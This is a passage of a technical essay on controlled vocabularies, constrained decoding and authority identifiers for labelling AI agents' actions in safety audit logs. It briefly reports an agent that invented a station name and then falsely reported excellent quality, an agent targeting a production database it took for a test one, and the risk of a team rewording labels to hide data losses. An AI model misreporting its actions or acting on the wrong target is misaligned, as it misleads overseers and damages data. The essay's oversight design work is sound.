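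"Other" helps only if the labeller notices that the case is unusual, so the team also needs to keep the full record next to the labels and read a random sample of entries under the common terms. These two habits answer much of the objection, though a sample will still miss behaviour that is both new and rare. Free labels aren't an obvious improvement, since an agent could just as well have called the renaming "config update".

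A list also reflects the concerns of the people who made it. Baldwin and Ghanavati used an ontology based on a 2021 draft of the AI Act, which predates ChatGPT, to analyze a document about the security risks of language models. Mukku and colleagues warn that induced lists, which a model generates, can also inherit the model's biases, and they advise people to review them. When people write a list themselves, others can at least ask them why a term is missing.

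So it matters who owns the list. CDAO proposes a voting body of data experts "not driven by fiscal or mission needs" to settle collisions and deviations and decide when a local term becomes a shared one. That is probably more process than a single company needs. In the IANA registry, two named experts review new values for the "incident status" field, which is closer to what a safety team could manage.

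A team shouldn't own the vocabulary used to count its own agents' actions. It would benefit if a lost table were recorded as an "edit" instead of "data deletion", and it could make that happen by rewording a scope note. But the engineers who run the agents know best which distinctions the records can support, so they should be able to propose terms and should test every draft on real entries. Auditors need the right to add a term for something that has never happened, since nobody else has much reason to ask for it.

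## Making the model choose from the list: constrained decoding

A model given the list will still occasionally write a label that isn't on it. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), the largest of three models trained on a fixed set of labels wrote an unlisted one for 100 of 39,172 test examples, or 0.26%. Most of these unlisted labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", but a search for the listed terms would miss them.

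Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would lead outside a permitted set of outputs. Every label in the record then comes from the list, but it may still be wrong. If no listed term fits the event, the model may have to pick a wrong one, and the entry will look like any other.

### How masking works

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token it can produce. The software that runs the model picks either the most likely token or one at random, weighted by the probabilities.

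Before the run, a program called a grammar engine turns the list into an automaton, a map of states that each specify what may come next. If the list contained only "delete_file" and "delete_table", the automaton could begin in a state that permits "delete", move to one that permits "_file" or "_table", and then stop. The engine can also convert a schema for JSON, a common text format for structured data, so one automaton can cover a whole entry, with fixed field names, a closed list for the action and free text for the reason.

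The engine then does the following at each step:

1. It looks up the current state and works out which tokens may follow.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The software picks a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

The sum in the third step is the permitted mass, the probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens together before masking. For a permitted token,

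new probability = old probability ÷ permitted mass.

The first step is the hardest to program because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, one token may span several units or contain only a fragment of one. Engines also differ in speed. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that the XGrammar engine took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. A company that rarely changes its list would hardly notice the delay, since the engine can reuse the automaton.

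Prompting and fine-tuning can make an unlisted label less likely, but only masking makes it impossible. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that this guarantee covers what the decoder can emit, but not the meaning of the output.

### A proof that masking can't hurt, and its assumption

Many engineers suspect that masking makes models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. Suppose the right label consists of T tokens, and call the permitted mass at each step Z₁, Z₂ and so on. Then

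masked probability of the label = original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Masking never lowers the probability of the right label if that label is permitted. The mask removes none of the label's tokens, so its new probability is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values. Each Z is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the product can't either. For example, if the model gives a one-token label a probability of 0.50 and the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.80, masking raises the label's probability to 0.625.

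A similar argument applies to software that always picks the most likely token. If the model would have written a permitted label without the mask, each of that label's tokens was already the most likely one, so masking other tokens doesn't change the output.

The proof compares two runs with the same prompt, the same expected format and the same reasoning before the answer. It also assumes that the constraint permits the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues consider this assumption easy to satisfy when the constraint only fixes the format and the answer field accepts any text. But a controlled vocabulary restricts the answer itself. If the right label isn't on the list, masking sets its probability to zero, however high it was before.

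### When the right label is not on the list

Suppose the company gives its agents three labels for file actions, "delete_file", "archive_file" and "other", each a single token. An agent sets some old files to expire in 30 days but hasn't deleted anything yet. The best label would be "set_expiry", but it isn't on the list, so the right choice is "other".

| Label | On the list | Before masking | After masking |
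|---|---|---|---|
| set_expiry | no | 0.60 | 0 |
| delete_file | yes | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| archive_file | yes | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| other | yes | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| all other unlisted labels | no | 0.09 | 0 |

The listed labels have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.31, so rescaling raises the probability of "delete_file" from 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ 0.31 = 0.81. The label recorded will be "delete_file", and anyone who looks up the probability will conclude that the model was fairly confident. But the model had put 69% of the probability on labels outside the list, which is a good reason to choose "other". Rescaling instead shares that 69% among the listed labels in proportion to their original probabilities, so most of it goes to "delete_file".

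Masking generally makes a model's output look more certain because the probability is spread over fewer options, whether or not those options are any good. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that masking consistently lowered entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, in a system that recommends software services.

A simple remedy is to store the permitted mass next to the label. The safety team could then read every entry with a value below, say, 0.5, which would include this one at 0.31. The team would need to test that threshold on real entries, because it can flag correct labels and miss wrong ones. If the model's top choice had been the unlisted label "remove_file", the mass would be just as low, but "delete_file" would be correct. A model given the list in its prompt may also assign almost no probability to unlisted labels even when nothing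 on the list fits, so a high value doesn't prove that the label is right.

The team should also measure the mass at the label, not over the whole entry. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give an example where the mass is close to zero for the opening tokens simply because the model would have started with an ordinary word such as "Ok", but the format requires a bracket.

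If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the team can ask the model for a label in its own words first, then for one from the list, and keep both. A free label of "set_expiry" next to a listed label of "delete_file" is an even clearer warning of a poor fit than a probability of 0.31.

Leaving a word off the list does less damage if another permitted word has a similar meaning. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and permitted only ten others, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, from 92.6% to 83.4% in the worst case. The models mostly found a permitted word with the right meaning, because the list contained one. The prompt still specified the blocked words as the answers, a mismatch that could easily occur if a company renames a term in the mask and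 forgets to update the prompt.

### Labels of several tokens

Most labels are longer than one token, and the software has to fix the beginning of a label before it generates the rest. This can distort the choice between two labels even when both are on the list.

Suppose an agent moves a file to cheaper storage with the command "mv", which can also rename files. The list contains "archive_file", which is right, and "restore_file", which is wrong. The model gives the highest probability to "rename_file", which is not on the list but begins with the same token, "re", as "restore_file".

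| Label | On the list | Before masking | After masking each token | After rescaling whole labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rename_file | no | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| archive_file | yes | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| restore_file | yes | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| all others | no | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, "re" has a probability of 0.60 (0.54 for "rename_file" plus 0.06 for "restore_file") and "archive" has 0.30. Both are permitted, so the software rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33 and will usually pick "re". If it does, the mask then blocks "name_file" and leaves only "store_file". The software records that the agent restored a file, although the model gave that label a probability of 0.06.

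The proof still holds, since the right label rose from 0.30 to 0.33, but it could have risen to 0.83 if the software had compared whole labels. According to *AdapTrack* (2025), masking shifts the odds between two permitted outputs by the ratio of the products of the permitted masses along their paths. These products are 0.90 for "archive_file" and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for "restore_file", so the odds shift tenfold in favour of "restore_file", the wrong label.

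*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same problem with 17 permitted outputs that are equally likely under the model. Each should come up one time in 17, but masking token by token favours some over others. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact correction would weight each token by the probability that the model goes on to complete a permitted output.

For a short list, the software can calculate the probability of each whole label, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and choose among the labels accordingly. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this impractical for large sets, but a dozen action types need only a dozen calculations. The company could also give each term a single-token code and define the codes in the prompt. A third option is beam search, which keeps several partial outputs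 at once. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps three, which takes roughly three times as much computation, to avoid getting stuck with a beginning that looks good but leads to a bad output.

### Valid output and correct output

Experiments on structured output mostly test form-filling and arithmetic, not labelling agent actions, but they do show that a valid entry can be far from correct.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema to fill in. Every model produced valid JSON in more than 84% of cases, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In one case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as 15 to 35 years old and a model entered "25 to 35", an error that no format check could catch.

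The scoring was strict and counted "USA" as wrong where the answer was "United States". A closed list would remove such errors. The main runs relied on the prompt alone, without schema enforcement. When Singh and colleagues added enforcement for three models on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, so enforcement did little to cause or correct wrong values.

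Masking helps more when models struggle with the format. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, and scored format and content separately.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Valid, masked | Content score, no mask | Content score, masked (XGrammar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
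| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the improvement came from correcting the form of values that were already right, such as a price written as text instead of a number. Masking could not add what a model had left out. On a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the mask, because the schema accepted a single call. Llama 1B did request the email and got full marks for it, although the message body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." An agent's records could also omit an action without failing validation. An agent that deleted a table and a backup could label only the table, and the entry would pass every check.

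Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the opposite effect in models of similar size. Across three small models and five kinds of task, enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without the mask, but the mask cut the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

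This result seems to conflict with the proof. If every output was valid without the mask, a mask that permits all valid outputs should have had nothing to remove. The mask may have been stricter than the validity check, which might accept fields in any order while the engine requires a fixed order. Ray doesn't isolate the cause but attributes the effect to the whole system, including the software that runs the model. One model, SmolLM2, scored differently when run with two different programs, and the schema also improved its accuracy in the main test.

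Constrained decoding can make large models less accurate too. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, compared ordinary JSON generation with JSON enforced by constrained decoding in 21 models on four simple cases. Accuracy changed little for most models, but Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% correct on the first try (it reached 100% after up to three corrections). A small Qwen coding model rose from 0% to 75%.

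The clearest gains came from constraints that contain true information about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% with or without forced JSON output, but 71.0% when the constraint permitted only answers of exactly four letters. In some cases the model had found all the right letters in its reasoning but dropped one when it wrote the answer. Qwen3.5 27B, which made few such slips, gained one point.

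A list of action types works like the four-letter rule if it covers every action. Using the mask to block impossible combinations of labels as well may be unwise, because it would turn errors that a program could flag into plausible entries.

### Reasoning first, then the label

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a structured format. Many engineers blamed the mask, but such comparisons often also changed the prompt and made the constrained model fit its reasoning into JSON, while the unconstrained model could reason in ordinary prose.

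*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these effects by giving six open models tasks in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: free text, a prompt that asked for a format, and the same prompt with a mask. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy rose or fell significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the change already appeared with the prompt alone.

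The remaining 1.6 points don't contradict the proof, because the test didn't meet the proof's conditions. The mask covered the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so it could change how the model reached that answer. Lee and colleagues also gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, which a mask would have blocked. Nguyen and colleagues scored such answers as wrong, which favours masking. In their test on school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 0% to 86.7% with a mask, mainly because only 0.2% of its outputs were in the required format without one.

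The practical remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final field. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in prose and then format the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Letting the model think before giving a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

Reddy and colleagues use the same idea. Their model first writes an unconstrained draft, then fills in the constrained answer with the draft still in its context. For a model with one billion parameters, the share of answers to school mathematics problems that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. In one example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With the mask alone it answers 27, which is the value of 2x −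 1, but with a draft it correctly answers 14.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that added fewer than 15. In this method, the model reasons and then switches to the constrained format within the same call.

Newer commercial models may need this less. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average when they had to use a format. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with a JSON mask, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points with an XML mask. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A company should therefore test the exact combination of model, format and engine it plans to use.

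Some label choices, such as the one between "data deletion" and "data move", require the model to reason about the record. The model writes the fields in order, so the schema should put a free-text description before the label field to let the model use the description when it chooses the label. The description also lets an auditor spot errors without any probabilities, for example when it reads "set old files to expire in 30 days" but the label reads "delete_file".

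### Long lists

A list of a few dozen terms fits into a prompt with all its scope notes. A list of thousands, like the one MEDLINE's indexers use, would be expensive to include every time, so it is tempting to send only the names of the terms.

Choosing from a long list seems to be harder when the model is given only the names of the terms. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the specially trained classifiers in 24 published papers with general decision models. One of them, Jev, did worse when it had to choose among many answers that it knew only by name, and this was the main cause on four of the test sets where it fell short. It also missed labelling rules that the names didn't convey. For example, an unchecked copy doesn't count as a "data move", but a labeller couldn't know that from the name.

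The alternative is to narrow the list first. Search software finds the 20 terms that look most relevant to an event and gives the model only those, with their scope notes. LabelMate's models matched developers' labels better with such a shortlist. But if the search leaves out the right term and the mask permits only the shortlist, the model can't choose that term, and the assumption behind the proof fails for that event.

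Suppose the shortlist contains the right term for 95% of events, and the model picks that term 90% of the time when it is listed. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, which may well be higher than with the full list. For a rare term such as "backup deletion", the search might succeed only 60% of the time, because it has few past examples to match. The model would then label at most 60% of backup deletions correctly, however good it is. Overall accuracy would barely show the problem, because these events are so rare.

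The safety team can limit the damage by adding the most serious terms and "other" to every shortlist. It should also use events that people have already labelled to measure how often the search finds each serious term when that term is the right one.

### Whether models choose "other" when they should

A good list with an "other" option satisfies the proof's assumption for every event, because every event then has a right choice. The option only helps if the model picks it when nothing else fits, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

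In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the above". The scores of 28 models fell by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The drop was smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer and then see that it isn't listed. In other subjects it has to compare the options, and one of them will always look best. Labelling an action resembles this comparison, unless the model describes the action before it sees the list.

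These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The wording of the option also mattered. Llama 8B was right 32% of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 13% when it read "Answer not found". Training on such questions raised a Llama 3 8B model from 29% to 58%, but its score fell from 64% to 55% on questions where "None of the above" was a wrong option.

Studies of text labelling found similar weaknesses. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), models sorting Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey used the category for unidentifiable and other answers much less often than human coders did. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, under one set of labelling rules, both Llama and Gemma got "Other" wrong more often than any other category, mainly because they confused it with "Assassination". Some clearer definitions helped both models, while others helped only one.

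Models can also use "other" too much. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. They instructed the models to choose "Other" when the topic was unclear and "No" when they couldn't tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models put about 75% of the comments under "Other". Compared with a human-calibrated reference, they missed 79% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. The paper also lists human calibration as future work, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction is plausible. Telling a model to choose a safe label when in doubt will hide the subtle cases, which are often the ones an auditor is looking for.

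The safety team can test for both errors by planting some events that fit no term and others that clearly fit one. Even a low rate of overuse matters. Suppose 1,000 of the company's million tool calls fit no term, and the model labels half of them "other". If it also labels 1% of the remaining 999,000 calls "other", those 500 calls will be mixed in with 9,990 that do fit a term. Whoever reads the "other" entries each month would then have about 870 to go through, of which roughly 42 are worth reading.

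## Canonical identifiers and authority records

A company's agents may act on thousands of databases, files and customers, and new ones appear every day. These don't fit easily into a schema the way a dozen action types do, so the company needs an authority file with one record for each.

Libraries keep such files for people, places and concepts, and call the practice authority control. Hickey and Toves (2014), in *Managing Ambiguity In VIAF*, list what a record in such a file generally contains. For the orders database, it might look like this:

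| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 48213 |
| Authorised form of the name | orders-prod |
| Variant names | the orders DB, main database |
| Related records | 50102 (test copy), 48977 (nightly backup) |
| Details that tell it apart | live customer orders, server address, date of creation |
| Source of the name | the database server's log |

An auditor can look up any of the three names to find the identifier 48213, then search for 48213 to find every entry with that number, whatever the agent called the database.

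### How libraries join their files

National libraries keep their own authority files, each with its own numbering. OCLC, a library cooperative, links these files in the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF). In April 2014, VIAF drew on 38 million name records from 36 institutions. Its software sorted them into 26 million clusters, each of which should stand for one person, organisation, place or work.

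The software compares records from different files in pairs and links two of them if enough details agree, such as a name and a book title, or the dates of birth and death. A series of plausible links can still connect records for different people. In an example from Hickey and Toves, a record for someone who lived from 1910 to 1980 matches one for someone born in 1910 with no date of death. That record also matches one for someone who lived from 1910 to 1970. The first and last records probably describe different people. The software therefore starts with groups in which every record links to every other. It then joins the groups with the best links first and tries to avoid joins that would put conflicting dates together.

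VIAF's builders want fewer than 1% of the pairs of records within a cluster to be wrong. They checked 300 random pairs and found no errors. This only just supports the target, because a sample of that size would show no errors about 5% of the time even if the true error rate were 1%.

Because of this caution, the software often can't link records that contain little more than a name. *Beyond VIAF* (Bianchini, Bargioni and Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2021) reports that half of VIAF's 22 million clusters for people contained a single record. Many of those people may appear in only one library's file, but some probably have other records that the software failed to match.

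### False merges and false splits

A false merge gives two things one identifier, as when VIAF put the painter Herbert E. Abrams and the physician Herbert L. Abrams, both born in 1920, into the same cluster. In a false split, the same thing has several identifiers. Alaric I, a king of the Visigoths, had ten VIAF numbers in June 2020 and still had four in April 2021.

False splits, where one resource has two identifiers, lower an audit query's recall. If the live orders database has two identifiers, with three data losses by agents logged under each, a search for one identifier finds half of the losses. False merges, where two resources share an identifier, lower precision. If the live database shares an identifier with its test copy, and agents wiped the test copy 300 times and deleted live data twice, a search for deletions under that identifier returns 302 entries, only two of which involve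 live data.

Splits are also easier to repair than merges. Adding a pointer from one number to the other makes every old entry findable. To undo a merge, someone has to go through all 302 entries and decide which database each one concerns, which may be impossible if the entries contain only the shared number. Bianchini and colleagues saw the same difference in VIAF. It usually merged duplicates within weeks of their appearing together in Wikidata, a public database anyone can edit, but took longer to separate people it had wrongly combined. A company should therefore keep two records apart when it is unsure, flag them as possible duplicates, and store the server address next to the number in every entry.

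Handing out identifiers freely doesn't remove the need to work out which ones stand for the same entity, as Hanging Together's *Getting identifiers created for legacy names* warns. A company can avoid much of this work by having its software issue a number when someone creates a database, but libraries often have to infer who an author was from a name and a few dates.

Deciding what counts as one thing is sometimes difficult. *Wikidata and authority files* (Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2026) describes some cataloguing rules that require one record per author and others that require separate records for an author's real name and each pseudonym. The US Library of Congress file has separate records for Thomas Jefferson as a person, as governor of Virginia and as president. A company faces a similar choice when it puts a new model behind "maintenance agent 12". If it gives the agent and the model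 version separate identifiers, an auditor can count by agent or by model version.

### Cimino's rules for codes

Medical vocabularies follow stricter rules than VIAF because doctors may need to interpret a diagnosis decades after someone coded it. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) sets out twelve requirements, several about identifiers.

Codes should have no built-in meaning. If 1280 belongs under 1200, and 1200 under 1000, people can read the hierarchy from the code, but each level has room for only ten entries, and nobody can move a concept without changing its code. Descriptive database names have a similar weakness. An agent may assume from the name "orders-prod" that a database is in production, even after the company has turned it into a test system. An arbitrary number such as 48213 avoids this problem.

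A concept's meaning must stay the same, though its name may change. Cimino allows "pacemaker" to become "implantable pacemaker" when the vocabulary adds another kind of pacemaker, because the old code still means the same thing. But "non-A-non-B hepatitis" can't become "hepatitis C", since a patient given the older diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C.

An old code should not be reused for a new concept. File paths are constantly reused in this way, as a path like "/backup/latest" may point to a different file every night.

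These rules are still in force. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a guide based on the January 2026 rules for the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, requires permanent codes without built-in meaning. According to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, every concept in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, also has a permanent identifier.

VIAF's numbers are less stable. Its software recalculates all clusters every month, so a record can move to another cluster, and VIAF can abandon a number and later revive it. Hickey and Toves see this fluidity as a substantial benefit, because any improvement to the matching takes effect everywhere at once. For an audit it would be a serious drawback, since the same query about last year could give different answers in March and April. A company should assign its numbers directly to the things they identify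 and keep any automatic matching as a separate list of suggestions.

Cimino also rejects terms such as "not elsewhere classified", because their meaning shrinks whenever the vocabulary gains a new term. This is a fair objection to having "other" in a list of actions. If the safety team adds a term for setting an expiry date, the number of "other" actions will fall even if the agents behave as before. Labellers still need the option, but nobody should compare its totals between years. Objects don't need an "other" term, because the software can store the agent's words and mark the object as unresolved.

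The same rules apply to everything that an agent record might name.

| Thing | What can go wrong with its name | Safer identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | two suppliers each offer a tool called "delete" | a number for each tool, plus its version |
| File | a new file takes over an old path | a number issued when the file is created |
| Customer | two customers share a name, or one changes it | the account number |
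| Policy | someone rewrites "rule 7" without renaming it | a new number for each wording |
| Agent | a team reuses the name of a retired agent | a number that nobody reuses |
| Model version | a supplier's short name switches to a newer model | the exact version that answered |

### The station called BOND-1

An agent that doesn't know an identifier may make one up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes such a case from Siemens. An agent running on Qwen3-32B answered questions about a simulated factory by calling tools that searched the factory's database, and the tools accepted any text as a station name.

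A user asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched for a station called "BOND-1", but the database listed it as S4, so the search returned nothing. The agent took the empty result to mean that no failures had been recorded and reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

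If an auditor misspells a database's name, her query will return zero deletions, which she could take to mean that nothing was deleted. Software should reject a query with an unknown identifier instead of returning zero.

Chethan proposes a contract of three operations between the agent, its tools and a file that describes the factory:

1. *Resolve* looks up the value the agent supplied. It returns the matching entry or an error with the list of valid values, and after an error no search takes place. For "BOND-1", the error lists S1 to S6, and the agent tries again with S4.
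2. *Contextualise* retrieves what the file contains about S4, such as its possible failure codes, the regulations that apply and the stations before and after it. The tool uses this to build the search.
3. *Annotate* attaches that context and the file's version number to the result, so that a later reader can see which definitions applied.

All agents in a session must use the same version of the file. It consists of lists and tables, without the logical rules that would let software draw inferences, though Chethan calls it an ontology. For this purpose, the file works much like an authority file.

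To test the design, Chethan simulated six businesses, from aerospace to warehousing, each with 12 tools, and asked one question per tool, 72 in all. The same model answered the questions once with free text for identifiers and once with a list of permitted values from the file. With free text, it invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), including "TABLET-PRESS-1" and "PICK-ZONE-A". With the list, it invented none.

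The other free-text results are less clear. The paper's table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31 invented identifiers, but according to the text, 27 of the 31 led to empty results and the other four to database errors. Both list 14 matching identifiers, but three of those were valid in a different business from the one in the question, so the model was right at most 11 times.

Those three errors show why a code should have only one meaning. S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace factory and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one. If every station had its own number, a number from the wrong factory would fail the lookup. The codes also follow the order of the line, so engineers adding a station between S3 and S4 would have to give it an out-of-order number or renumber the later stations.

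Any model would score zero with this software, because it rejects every value that isn't on the list. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values, without the contextual information, would probably have prevented most of the errors. The experiment didn't test simpler remedies, such as giving the model examples of valid identifiers in its prompt. The 43% figure applies to one model, and a stronger one might invent fewer identifiers.

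One author both designed the system and judged the quality of its answers, with no outside panel. Five of the businesses had six stations each and the sixth had 14, while a real plant can have thousands of pieces of equipment. All 72 answers with the list were correct, but "the bonding station" is easy to find among six. Choosing among 300 databases, four of which contain orders, would be much harder.

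### Choosing from large official lists

Medical coding offers better evidence on long lists. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on assigning SNOMED CT codes to hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked without a lookup, 11 to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the US edition. Some were obsolete, and others came from another country's edition. The models were almost as likely to invent a code for a common concept as for a rare one.

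In one version of the test, the models received the exact phrases to code. Opus did best, with this result for every 100 phrases:

| Opus's code | Phrases | Would a check against the official list catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| right | 45 | nothing to catch |
| does not exist | 14 | yes |
| exists but is wrong | 41 | no |

Such a check would remove every invented code and still leave almost as many wrong codes as right ones.

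Invented codes can look convincing. One model in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) wrote "Z99.999W", which has the form of a code from ICD-10, an older version of the disease classification, but matches no entry. SNOMED codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so software can reject about nine in ten random numbers without looking them up.

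Born and colleagues also tested a version in which software first found the five SNOMED concepts with official names most similar to each phrase, and the model chose one. Invented codes almost disappeared, but only 16 to 20% of the models' answers were right, probably partly because the right concept was often missing from the five. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and that system produced part of the reference answers, so the accuracy figures may be too low. The counts of invented codes don't depend on those answers.

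Another study had much better results with a search. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. Each model received an expression with a list of search results and was asked for a code from a primary-care classification. Twenty-eight models reached an F1 above 0.8, and the best reached 0.87. Always taking the first search result scored 0.80, so most of the models' performance came from the search.

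The search index contained 73,563 expressions, including colloquial terms and acronyms, for a classification of about 1,300 categories. The SNOMED search covered only official names. The tasks also differed in other ways, but a good list of variant names probably explains part of the gap. If so, adding "the orders DB" to a database's record may help a company more than switching to a better model.

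Language models often come close to the right clinical code. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most near misses occurred at the finest levels of the hierarchy. An agent might similarly choose the right server but the wrong table, and this could be a serious error if it is about to delete a table.

A lookup can also produce a false merge when the right entry is missing. In *An Agentic Hybrid Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approach to Knowledge Graph Generation* (Jouffroy, Jouanneau and Palyart, 2026), a model matched the skills that freelancers list in their profiles to Wikidata identifiers, and got 19.1% of a hand-checked set wrong. Wikidata had no entry for "web project management", so that skill could be matched to "project management". The researchers added a second step in which a model looks for such cases and proposes a new entry. Similarly, if a test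 database has no record of its own, an agent's lookup might return the live database as the closest match, giving the agent a valid identifier for the wrong target.

### A lookup step for agents

These results suggest how a company could design the lookup:

1. The agent describes the object in its own words, and the software searches both authorised and variant names.
2. If there is one clear match, the software returns the number with a short description, such as "live customer orders". If there are several, it shows them all. If there are none, it says so and doesn't offer the nearest one as a match.
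3. Before a command runs, the software compares the number the agent chose with the number of the database that the command will reach. If they differ, the command stops.
4. The record keeps both numbers, the agent's own words and the version of the authority file.

The third step could help an agent that mistakes a production database for a test one, as in Antipov's report. The agent would look up "test database" and get 50102, but its command would go to 48213. Restricting the agent to listed values would not catch the mistake, because both numbers are on the list.

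A company whose agents depend on a lookup also has to plan for when the lookup fails. *VIAF Governance Concerns about the Refurbished VIAF Web and API Interfaces* (2025) reports that a redesign of VIAF's interfaces introduced critical errors that affected much of the service. If the lookup is down, agents could go ahead with harmless actions, marking the object as unresolved, and postpone deletions.

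### What an identifier leaves open

Shared identifiers are most useful when the evidence lies in several systems. Chethan gives the example of a temperature sensor that one team calls TT-4201, another %IW64 and a third ReflowZone4. An agent without a link between these names will treat the readings as coming from three separate sources. Answering the auditor's question about deletions requires the agent's record, the backup system's log and perhaps an approval ticket. If all three contain the identifier 48213, software can match them without guessing from names.

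But the number only identifies the database. Cimino makes a similar point about "myocardial infarction", which has one clear meaning as a concept but implies different things about a patient in "history of myocardial infarction", "family history of myocardial infarction" and "no myocardial infarction". A search for 48213 returns the records of an agent that dropped a table, an agent that asked to drop one and was refused, and an agent that only read some rows.

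Labellers can disagree about which action type fits an event even when each type has its own number. Medical coders need rules for choosing codes as well as the codes themselves. In an example from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, a model coded a patient's difficulty walking as well as the displaced disc that caused it. Both codes exist and describe the patient, but the coding rules call for only the disc.

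Applying a policy takes the same kind of judgment. A record can identify the table an agent dropped and the exact wording of the rule in force at the time, but someone still has to decide whether a rule that lets agents "remove unused data" covered a table that only looked unused.

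## Mapping free labels after the fact, or reading the raw text instead

A company that introduces a vocabulary today may already have a year of records in which its agents labelled their actions in free wording. To count last year's deletions, its safety team can assign vocabulary terms to those existing records, which is called post-hoc mapping. It can also ignore the labels and have a language model read the raw records whenever an auditor asks a question. With either method, a model may have to judge a million entries, and even a small error rate can ruin a count of rare events.

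### From "purge" to "data deletion"

A typical mapping pipeline has five steps:

1. Software cleans the spelling, as in LabelMate.
2. An embedding model turns each label into a list of numbers, and labels with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Purge" ends up close to "wipe", although the words look nothing alike.
3. For each label, the software proposes candidates, such as the ten vocabulary terms with the closest numbers.
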